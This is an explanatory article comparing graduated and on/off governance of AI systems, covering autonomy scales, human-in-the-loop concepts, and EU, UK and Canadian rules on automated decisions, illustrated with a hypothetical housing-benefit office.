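# Graduated versus binary governance of AI systems: levels from full human control to full autonomy

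## What it means to govern an AI system by degrees

Governing an AI system means settling who may decide and act, under what checks, and who answers for the result. For example, a bank that lets a program move money has to settle which payments the program may make alone, who can stop a payment, and who explains a wrong one to the customer. Under binary governance, rules either permit or forbid a system or a particular use of it. Graduated governance gives a system more or less authority in steps, with different controls at each step.

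Everyday definitions of AI tend to be binary. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, defines an AI system as one that "either assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers. But one of its examples is software that sorts immigration applications by risk of fraud, to inform how much human oversight each application gets. This software influences how closely people examine an application, which is not quite assisting the caseworker with a decision and not replacing the caseworker either.

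An invented example makes the steps between the two easier to see. A housing-benefit office handles 10,000 claims a month, and its AI system could make three kinds of decision about them: 1,000 requests for missing documents, 6,000 grants and 3,000 refusals. A single switch has to treat all of these alike. If the office forbids the system, officers write every routine letter themselves; if the office permits it without conditions, the system can turn down 3,000 claims a month with nobody looking. Three switches, one for each kind of decision, would already be an improvement. A scale adds positions between off and on, and each position is a level. For the refusals the levels look like this:

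| Level | How the office handles a refusal |
| --- | --- |
| Full human control | An officer reads the claim, decides and sends the letter; the software at most carries out explicit commands |
| Decision support | The system recommends a refusal; an officer decides and sends the letter |
| Decision direction | The system settles that the claim fails; the office expects an officer to carry that out |
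| Approval | The system prepares the refusal and sends it only after an officer agrees |
| Veto | The system sends the refusal unless an officer objects in time |
| Full autonomy | The system decides and sends the letter, and no officer takes part in the case |

"Decision direction" has no standard definition; the sense in the table is a working one.

### What a system can do, may do and does

People often confuse three facts about a system. Its capability is what it can technically do. Its permitted level is the level the responsible organisation or the law authorises for a task. Its actual level is the one at which the system and its users operate in practice. All three can differ at once. For example, the benefit system may be able to decide grants alone, the office may permit it to pay only after an officer agrees, and the officers may agree to everything without reading it because they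 are behind with their work.

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment, such as a computer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and argues that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator may run all day with nobody watching.

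Staff at the oil company ExxonMobil separate capability from permission when they review AI projects. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a job but still need approval first. They rate each system separately for capability and for what the company allows, and they hold that an agent should never have more autonomy than the company is prepared to answer for. One of their deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do this unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt downstream data, so a person approves the consequential ones. Another system answers questions for oil-field engineers, who have some 20,000 field reports a year to review. It can plan and carry out tasks that people define, but the company limits it to giving advice, partly because equipment of the wrong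 size can't be corrected once it is down the well.

The ExxonMobil scheme caps a system's permitted level according to its capability, so a system with the lowest capability rating gets the lowest permitted level. This is hard to reconcile with the calculator agent, and Zheng and colleagues themselves accept that a weaker system may have more freedom within a narrow scope. The ideas are probably consistent only if reviewers rate capability for a particular task rather than for the system as a whole.

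Permission can also depend on rules from outside the organisation. The interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) include a defence-surveillance case in which national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions. That law prevents the system from acting with only human supervision, however good the system gets.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers define and test agents, finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. A high score is evidence of what a system can do, but not of how much anyone should let it do or how much its users already let it do.

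Learning a system's actual level of autonomy requires looking at how people use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) does this for Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approve every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns against 5% for beginners. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, but a count of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors users missed. Users are free to change the approval setting, so none of this is misconduct, but an employer who relied on the default and wrote "a person approves each action" into a policy could be wrong about a large share of sessions.

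### In, on and out of the loop

Degrees of control are usually described by whether a human is in, on, or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system acts only with a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, it acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines the terms roughly this way, and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied very similar definitions to weapons.

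Baum and Laux (2026) draw the distinction more sharply in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and they can only prevent or change them. A simple test is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. If a grants officer falls ill, grants that need the officer's approval are delayed, while grants the officer can only veto are still paid. An influential automation scale from 2000 lists approval and veto as neighbouring steps. Baum and Laux object that this presents a difference in kind as a difference in degree.

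Even in this sharper form, the labels are too coarse for most decisions. Decision support, decision direction and approval all count as "in the loop" because in each, nothing happens until a person acts. An officer who weighs a recommendation against the file gets the same label as one who carries out the system's decision.

"On the loop" covers an even wider range of arrangements. Human Rights Watch describes an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and quotes an expert who says its operator has half a second to override it. At the other extreme, a manager who reads through last month's refusals is also on the loop in Baum and Laux's scheme, which distinguishes real-time from delayed correction. That review may improve next month's decisions, but it doesn't help a family the office has already turned down unless someone reopens the claim. In *Losing Humanity*,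 Human Rights Watch calls a weapon fully autonomous if a person is nominally on the loop but supervises it too little to make a difference.

One label rarely fits a whole system. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can at most adjust the sensitivity of the braking beforehand. It makes more sense to assign a level to each task, as the benefit office would have to do with its requests, grants and refusals.

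Writers also disagree on the vocabulary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three lineages: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons under human supervision, which *Losing Humanity* had classed as "human on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, prefer "human in command" for the person with ultimate authority. In their examples, this role is hard to distinguish from that of a human in the loop. The researcher in command approves,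 modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, and the researcher in the loop reviews the system's choice of trial participants.

The most serious gap is that no label shows whether the person has any effect. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" with greenwashing because it makes a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They also point to a legal incentive to use a token human, since some protections in EU data law cover only decisions "based solely on automated processing" and an organisation can escape them by putting a person somewhere in the process. They suggest asking instead who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention changes anything.

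A system's level of autonomy does not show how well people oversee it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux in holding that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all. If so, a well-prepared supervisor with a veto may protect claimants better than an officer who clicks "approve" all day, even though the system has more autonomy under a veto. The level also does not show how bad a mistake would be. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether anyone can reverse an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

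### From undersea vehicles to AI agents

The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a circuit in remote-controlled machines, in which sensors fed a controller, the controller drove motors, and the sensors picked up the result. Supervisory control added a person, who gave occasional instructions and received reports while a computer at the far end handled the moment-to-moment work. This suited machines on slow communications links, which were hard to steer by hand, at a time when nobody could yet build a robot to do such jobs alone. A benefit decision has no such circuit, because the letter goes out and nothing routinely comes back. Wilson and colleagues think the metaphor is misleading for this reason.

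Once a computer could do part of the work, designers had to decide how much it should do. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described how the operator's control of undersea vehicles varies with the degree of automation, and their ten-level scale is still a reference point. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, found operators doing similar jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships and urban transit.

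Finer distinctions seemed unnecessary for much of the AI that came later, because a model produced a score or a paragraph and a person did the rest. AI agents changed this because they have tools, which are software that lets them run code, send messages or operate other programs. If the benefit system has access to the office's mail and payment software, it can refuse or pay a claim itself instead of only drafting a refusal. Its mistakes are then actions rather than bad advice that an officer might ignore.

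Agents also take many more steps than a person can comfortably check. Claude Code asks a person to approve each action by default, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* overstates the problem when it calls such approval over a long task "impossible by construction". But approving each action does become less practical as the steps multiply. Anthropic estimates, using its own model to classify the records, that people have some involvement in 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks and in 67% on highly complex ones. Someone therefore has to choose which actions get a person's attention, and they can't do that with a single switch for the whole agent.

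### A level on paper and a level in the software

Suppose the benefit office chooses approval for its 6,000 monthly grants, and a manager writes "a person approves payments" into the policy document. This classifies the task but doesn't change the software. If the payment program accepts any instruction from the AI system's account without checking that an officer has agreed, the money leaves as soon as the system issues the instruction. The actual level is then full autonomy, although the permitted level is approval. The office may not notice for months, because most of the grants may well be correct and people who get their money seldom complain.

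Implementing the level is a separate job, which here means changing the payment program to reject any payment without a recorded approval and making sure the AI system cannot write that record itself. Zheng and colleagues describe similar controls for the sensor-data system. Each request carries the user's identity through to the tool that acts on it, the software limits how many times the agent can repeat a cycle, and an unalterable log records what happened. They credit these controls with keeping the system from slipping into unsupervised operation, but leave a broader evaluation of their framework to future work.

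The software can also be stricter than the office's rules. If the office permits the system to send document requests on its own, but the software still holds each one until an officer clicks, 1,000 letters a month wait for no reason. The officers will probably report this problem quite soon.

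## When to use an on/off rule and when to use a scale

An organisation has to decide whether to use levels of autonomy before it can make its software keep to one. An on/off rule is easier to write and to explain to staff, and for some uses of AI it is also safer.

### The case for a switch

An on/off rule can be very easy to check if it concerns something observable. If the benefit office forbids its AI system to send refusals, an inspector only has to find out whether the system's account can send them, which one test letter will show. If the office permits refusals "with supervision appropriate to the risk", the inspector has to judge the risk, the supervision and whether one suits the other, and two competent inspectors could easily disagree. "No refusal without proper consideration by an officer" is also an on/off rule, but an inspector would struggle to verify it because proper consideration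 is hard to observe.

An on/off rule can also make it clear who is liable. Car engineers use a scale of six driving levels. At one of the middle levels, the car drives itself but the driver has to be ready to take over. After a crash at that level, the driver and the manufacturer can each plausibly blame the other. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the levels with a legal threshold. A feature counts as self-driving if it can drive the car safely and legally while nobody controls the car or watches the road in order to step in immediately. Once the government authorises such a feature, prosecutors generally can't charge the person in the driving seat over how the car drives while the feature is on, and a company named in the authorisation is responsible instead. Without an authorisation, that person counts as the driver, however much of the driving the car does.

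The Act still allows for degrees. Only some features will need a person on board who can take over after a warning, and an authorisation can restrict a feature to particular roads or conditions. The threshold is largely untested, since the government's 2025 timetable put full implementation in the second half of 2027.

A scale is easier to weaken gradually than an on/off rule. Suppose officers at first read every refusal. As the backlog grows, a manager cuts this to half of them, then to a tenth, and later to only those the system marks as doubtful. Each step is small and supported by a month of good results, but nobody ever decides that the system should refuse claims alone. If a rule required an officer to decide every refusal, the manager would have to ask for a change to the rule, and someone could say no. The rise in auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users may be this kind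 of drift, though it could also be justified trust.

The argument for an on/off rule is probably strongest where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Organisations that use a scale usually grant some authority, look at the results and adjust, which works only if they can recover from mistakes. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. If the computers had had the authority to respond, reducing that authority afterwards could not have fixed the problem.

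### A ban that needs a scale

Mitchell and colleagues argue for a much broader on/off rule than one for nuclear weapons. They think nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" uses a scale of five levels to define full autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths that developers wrote. At the third, it chooses which tool to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it also chooses which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, full autonomy, the model creates and runs new code.

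Mitchell and colleagues draw the line below the top level mainly because developers can no longer block an agent's actions in advance once it writes its own code. On the four lower levels, developers control the code the agent can reach, so they can block communication with third parties, for example. An agent that writes its own code can cause a security breach that its developers never thought of. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness, and concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people hand over control. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, over which people keep some control.

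Mitchell and colleagues' claim of "no clear benefit" is stronger than their analysis supports. They also find that agents become more helpful, by design, with each level of autonomy, and that accurate agents could make people more efficient as the level rises. Perhaps most of this benefit is available one level below the top, but the paper doesn't estimate how much the top level adds. It does consider people who want full autonomy, some of whom hope that it will counterbalance human error or that artificial general intelligence will help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that humans should always keep some control, which mostly restates their position.

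The line is also hard to find in practice. The table of the five levels puts any system that creates and executes new code at the top, forbidden level, and Claude Code does this as its normal work. But the definition in the text adds "beyond predefined constraints", so it would probably permit a coding agent that can reach only one folder and has no network access, even though the table would forbid it.

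This full autonomy also differs from the kind in the benefit office. A simple program that pays grants with nobody involved is fully autonomous by the office's definition, but it is near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because it only picks between paths that its developers wrote. Someone who wants to ban full autonomy has to specify whether the ban covers what the system can build or the absence of a person, since many systems meet only one of these conditions.

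### The case for degrees

The main argument for a scale is that AI systems differ too much for one standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) warn in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that rules without gradations will either create needless barriers or leave dangerous gaps in oversight. An agent that carries out a fixed workflow may need little supervision, whereas one that acts independently may need safety testing and continuous monitoring. A single standard would either make the first agent pointless to use or leave the second with too little oversight.

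Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents by four properties: autonomy, the complexity of their goals, how many kinds of task they can handle, and efficacy, or how much they can change in the world. A financial adviser that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes them, even if both run on the same model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate efficacy from 0 to 5 by combining the range of an agent's effects with the place where it operates. An agent with a small set of possible actions scores 1 if it operates in a simulation, 2 if it can affect the world only through people, and 3 if it acts directly on physical objects.

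Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of real systems show why an on/off rule based on autonomy alone would work badly. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to tools such as a web browser, get the same intermediate rating for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy because it can affect only the game, while Sonnet gets 3 because it can also act through other software. A rule that forbade this level of autonomy would stop a program from playing a board game, and a rule that permitted it would put no limits on what Sonnet does with a browser. A separate on/off rule for each model wouldn't solve this, because the same model can have very different ratings depending on the tools developers attach to it. The ratings are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own judgments, and they call their efficacy scale initial guidance that needs refinement, but the contrast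 between these two systems doesn't depend on exact numbers.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject the idea that every system should eventually reach the top of the scale, though a scale can give that impression. More autonomy saves human effort only because people direct the system less often or less strongly, and at full autonomy the person in charge has lost control. They make an exception for systems whose effects are wholly contained and whose capabilities are both "robustly aligned" and significantly limited, which might include a Go program. Mitchell and colleagues make no such exception, but a system with wholly contained effects would hardly be acting beyond predefined constraints, so the two papers probably disagree less than they seem to.

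A scale also takes work to maintain, because someone has to assign the levels, settle borderline cases, and do both again when the system changes. An office that handles three kinds of decision can manage this, but one that handles 300 may do it so carelessly that a few simple prohibitions would have protected people better.

### "Solely" automated decisions

The best-known on/off rule for automated decisions is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Outside these exceptions, the organisation generally needs a person involved in such decisions, so whether the rule applies depends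 largely on what counts as "solely" automated.

Wilson and colleagues noted that this kind of rule tempts organisations to add a token human. To find out whether someone is really taking part, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* looking at the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. All five come in degrees. A caseworker can have some authority to disagree and some time to read the file, and the regulator then has to decide how much is enough. The rule still gives a yes-or-no result, but it has lost most of the advantage of being easy to check.

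Organisations can also split a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and lenders use its scores. A person who was refused a loan because of SCHUFA's information asked for more detail about the score. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't have got an explanation from either company, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender wouldn't have known how the score was calculated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in case C-634/21, that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judgment extends the on/off rule to a stage before the formal decision, but it also adds another question of degree, because courts now have to work out what "strongly" means.

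The same problem arises within a single organisation. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), reports that most employers believed their recruitment software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice they were using it to make solely automated ones. A recruiter who rejects everyone below a certain score can sincerely feel that she made the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the body that supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions (the EDPS), proposes a stricter default. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. The EDPS proposes this as good practice, not as an interpretation of the law.

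A more basic objection is that a system can do great harm without making the decision. *When is a decision automated?* gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the government resigned in 2021. The system assessed risk but did not take the decisions. Thousands of families went into debt after false accusations, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. A rule about solely automated decisions, read literally, would not have covered the system. The reasoning in SCHUFA might have, if officials drew strongly on the risk assessment, but families would first have had to prove that they did.

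### What the switch turns on

The UK has kept the binary test but changed its consequences. *Automated individual decision-making*, the relevant section of the UK's version of the GDPR, now treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes it as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The safeguards, listed in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, require the organisation to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

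An on/off rule can also trigger duties instead of banning a system. The older rule allowed the system to be used only if a human was involved, while the new one mostly lets people ask for human involvement afterwards. The change matters a lot to a family without rent money, because they first have to understand the refusal and then object to it. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the change removes an existing right for every decision except those that use "special category" data, which is sensitive information such as a person's health or ethnicity. However, the old right may have protected people less than it appeared to, because organisations could avoid it by using a token reviewer, and the new safeguards at least apply openly to automated decisions.

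The 2025 Act also lets ministers specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could make the line much clearer, but they could also move it without a new Act of Parliament, so the on/off rule is easier to weaken than it seems.

In the meantime, organisations have to apply the test themselves. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on the use of AI in public services, points out that under UK law human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and can also be a duty in its own right. In both roles, the review has to be more than a token gesture. Some public bodies promise more than the law now demands. Wyre Council's *Automated decisions*, a notice from an English local authority, rules out any solely automated decision with a significant impact on the reader. But the notice describes this as a decision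 "without human involvement", omitting the word "meaningful", so an officer could keep the promise as worded by approving everything without review.

### Four levels and two settings in Canada

Canada's federal government uses a scale. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by the likely impact of their decisions, not by their autonomy. The impact ranges from little or none, with brief and reversible effects, to very high, with irreversible and perpetual ones. Higher levels are meant to bring stricter controls, including more human involvement.

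Canada's directive uses a scale only for systems that first pass an on/off test of whether it applies. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out five conditions, and a system has to meet all of them. The line is in a different place from the European one. A system that recommends approving or denying a benefit is covered even if an officer makes the final decision, and so is one that only summarises a client's file so that an officer can determine eligibility. The Canadian rule would therefore cover a Dutch-style risk score without anyone having to prove how closely officials followed it. The directive does not cover checking that a form has no empty mandatory fields or applying an age limit that the regulations state clearly.

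The four levels have only two rules for human involvement. In the version that applied until June 2025, systems at Levels I and II could make decisions without direct human involvement, while at Levels III and IV a person had to make the final decision and the process had to include specific points for human intervention. Other controls increased more gradually. For example, systems at Levels I and II needed no approval to operate, those at Level III needed approval from the department's deputy head, and those at Level IV needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

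The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for the 2025 amendment, kept the two settings and specified what people would do in each. At the lower levels, they would have to take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At the higher levels, they would have to review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. From Level II upwards, clients would get an individual explanation whenever a decision denied them a benefit. The government adopted an amendment on June 24, 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials among the improvements. The extent of human involvement still rises with the impact level, according to the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated May 2026.

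It makes sense that a four-step scale ends in a yes or no on who makes the final decision, the question people care about most, because that question has only a few possible answers. Departments have more room to vary the number of expert reviewers or the seniority of the person who signs.

Scoring on a scale can also move a system across an important line. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, such as consultations and audit trails. A department that gets at least 80% of the points for these measures can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum and is in Level III, which starts at 51%. After the deduction it has 76.5 points, or 45%, and is in Level II. If the line for human decisions is still between those two levels, a person no longer has to make the final decision,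 although a wrong refusal would hurt a client as much as before.

The deduction makes some sense, since good safeguards reduce risk. Canada also limits the opportunities for drift, because implementing the safeguards that a level requires doesn't lower the level, and a department has to complete a new assessment to change it. Still, someone who thinks a person must always make a certain kind of decision shouldn't rely on a total score to ensure this, because enough points elsewhere can outweigh the kind of decision being made.

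### Hard limits inside a scale

The remedy is a hard limit, which is an on/off rule inside a graduated scheme that no one can waive, however good the system's record. In the benefit office, one hard limit could be that the AI system never changes the bank account a claimant is paid into. Even if the system handled 50,000 grants without a mistake and the office trusted it with larger payments, it still couldn't change an account number, and no manager could let it do so in an urgent case.

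The requirement for a human decision at Canada's upper levels is close to a hard limit but doesn't quite meet this definition, because departments can ask a government review board for exceptions to the directive's requirements. A legislature can change any rule it has made, but a limit is still hard if the people who run the system, and who have a backlog to clear, can't change it.

The EU's AI Act uses both an on/off rule and a scale. It bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring. It lists other uses as high-risk, such as systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. For these, Article 14 requires human oversight that matches the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) traces these rules to a need for more comprehensive oversight of high-risk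 systems than the GDPR provides.

Article 14 also contains an on/off rule. When a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces on camera, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This applies however accurate the system is, though there are exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025, but its high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for the listed uses, such as benefits, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A benefit office in the EU therefore can't rely on Article 14 to settle its arrangements in 2026, although Article 22 of the GDPR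 already applies.

Scales also need on/off rules for a more practical reason. When the benefit system tries to send a refusal letter, the mail program can let the letter through, hold it or stop it. Under full autonomy it lets the letter through, under approval it holds the letter for an officer, and under a veto it holds the letter for a set time. At every level with less autonomy it stops the letter, because only an officer may send one. The mail program therefore handles decision support and decision direction the same way, and the two levels differ in what the office expects of its officers.

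The office therefore has to translate its scale into conditions that software can test. The payment program can apply "Hold every grant above £1,000 until an officer agrees", but not "More supervision for riskier grants". The £1,000 threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, since a grant of £1,001 is no more dangerous than one of £999. A scale also has arbitrary thresholds, but each makes a smaller change in supervision, so misplacing one usually does less damage than misplacing the single threshold of an on/off rule.

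### Choosing for the benefit office

Four questions are enough to make the first choice for most tasks:

1. Does the law require a person to decide? If so, make that a hard limit.
2. Could a single mistake do damage that the organisation can't repair, or can't repair in time? If so, use a switch and keep the final action away from the system.
3. Do the cases differ enough to need different checks? If they do, use a scale. If they don't, one rule for all of them will do.
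4. Can an outsider tell from the software or the records on which side of each line a case falls? If not, redraw the line around something visible.

A mistaken request for a missing document takes some of the claimant's time and causes some worry, but the office can withdraw it. The 1,000 requests a month are much alike, and Canada's guide treats a check for empty mandatory fields as clerical work outside the directive. An on/off rule that allows the system to send these requests seems right here. However, the office should check what happens after a request is sent. If its software closes a claim when no document arrives within 14 days, a mistaken request can lead to a refusal that nobody decided on. The system needs a hard limit that prevents it from closing claims.

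**Grants.** The 6,000 monthly grants call for a scale because they vary a lot. Many involve a steady income and a rent that matches the lease. In others the records contradict each other, and a family that gets too much may have to pay it back. The office could begin by requiring approval for all grants and later move the simplest to a veto. The EDPS recommends that a welfare system alert an officer when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, and hand over the case if necessary. The office can make the payment program hold those cases. The ban on changing bank accounts applies throughout.

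The law covers automated decisions to grant a benefit as well as decisions to refuse one. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities count both receiving and being denied housing benefit as legal effects. An EU office that lets the system approve claims on its own therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, most likely a law that authorises the practice. A British office would have to provide the safeguards in the 2025 Act.

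**Refusals.** A household that loses its benefit by mistake may lose its home before an appeal succeeds, so the damage can be permanent even if the office later reverses the decision. In the EU, Article 22 prohibits solely automated refusals unless an exception applies. In the UK, the prohibition remains, with exceptions, for decisions that use special category data, such as the information about illness or disability that housing claims often contain. The office should adopt a hard limit that no refusal goes out unless an officer has decided it. To make compliance visible, the mail program can reject any refusal that lacks an officer's own written reason.

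A scale is still useful on the permitted side of that line. The system could draft the whole refusal for the officer to check when a claimant plainly lives outside the area, but it might only collect the documents when hardship is disputed. Officers also need enough time to decide each case. With ten officers and 20 working days a month, each officer has to decide 15 refusals a day, which leaves about half an hour per refusal if they do nothing else. If they have much less time than that, they will probably start pasting in standard reasons, which the mail program will accept.

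## The main scales and what their levels mean

A benefit office that wants a scale for its grants can choose from many that engineers and researchers have published since the 1970s. But the scales measure different things, and the same number can stand for very different arrangements. To compare them, suppose the office starts by requiring approval for every grant. The system collects the claimant's income and rent records, calculates the grant and prepares the payment, but the payment program releases the money only after an officer approves it.

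### Ten levels for dividing a job

Sheridan and Verplank's scale of 1978 divides one job between a person and a computer:

1. The person does the whole job, and the computer at most carries out the result.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person can ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
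6. The computer selects an action and gives the person enough warning to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if someone asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report.
10. The computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

The grant system is at level 5, which is approval. Levels 2 and 3 are decision support, level 6 is a veto, and levels 7 to 10 are forms of full autonomy. Level 4 is close to decision direction, but it leaves the person free to ignore the computer's choice.

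The steps on this scale are not evenly spaced. Moving grants from level 5 to level 6 puts the officer on the loop instead of in it, in Baum and Laux's terms. Moving them from level 7 to level 8 changes only what the office hears afterwards. That still matters, because an officer who gets a list of yesterday's grants may notice a wrong one before the family has spent the money. The numbers show only the order of the levels, so a system at level 8 can't be said to have twice the autonomy of one at level 4. Sheridan later said he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the descriptions.

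### Four functions with separate ratings

A single level also leaves out how the officer learns about the case. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers rate each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. The grant system rates high for gathering and analysing, because it finds the records and calculates the entitlement. It rates in the middle for deciding, because it proposes a grant that an officer must approve, and high for acting, because software then pays the money.

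Suppose two offices both require an officer to approve the system's proposal. In the first, officers compare the proposal with the claimant's documents. In the second, they see only a summary that the system wrote, and the summary leaves out a letter about irregular weekend work. Both systems are at level 5 on the older scale, but the second office has automated much more of the information gathering and analysis, and its officers have little chance of noticing the missing letter.

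Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a guide to what designers should automate, and to what extent. They wanted designers to consider first how automation affects people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. They put the effects on people first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an officer whose job is to check entitlements may no longer recognise a wrong one if she hasn't calculated any herself for two years.

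The disadvantage of four ratings is the number of combinations. Even with only three settings for each function (low, middle and high), there are 81. An office would probably use five or six of these and have to name them, so it would again have something like a list of levels.

### Six levels for driving

The best-known scale is J3016, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which describes how much of the driving a car's features do:

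| SAE level | What the car does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At most gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with steering or with speed | Does the rest of the driving and watches the road |
| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the car requests it |
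| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and reaches a safe state by itself if something goes wrong | Need not take over in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Need not drive at all |

Each step up this scale changes something different. At level 3, the car takes over watching the road. At level 4, it also takes over dealing with failures. Level 5 differs from level 4 only in where and when the car can drive. A level 4 shuttle confined to one business park may therefore be much simpler than its level would lead people to expect.

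The benefit system doesn't fit on this scale, partly because driving is continuous. Approving every turn of the wheel would take a driver about as much effort as steering, so none of the levels depends on a person approving each action. The office could still use the idea of limiting a level to certain conditions. For example, it could define a level for claims with one employer and a standard lease, and send all other claims to an officer.

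In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) credits J3016 with giving regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers a shared vocabulary, and proposes six similar levels for AI agents. Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, presented the levels as a draft for discussion. At Level 0, the system only informs people. At Level 1, a person approves each action. At Level 2, a person approves a whole plan, and the agent then carries out its steps without asking again. At Level 3, the agent acts alone within set boundaries, such as expenses of up to $1,000, and refers anything beyond them to a person. At Level 4, it acts across a broad range of tasks while people watch for anything unusual. At Level 5, it can set its own goals, and Reavis doesn't think any business should deploy such a system today.

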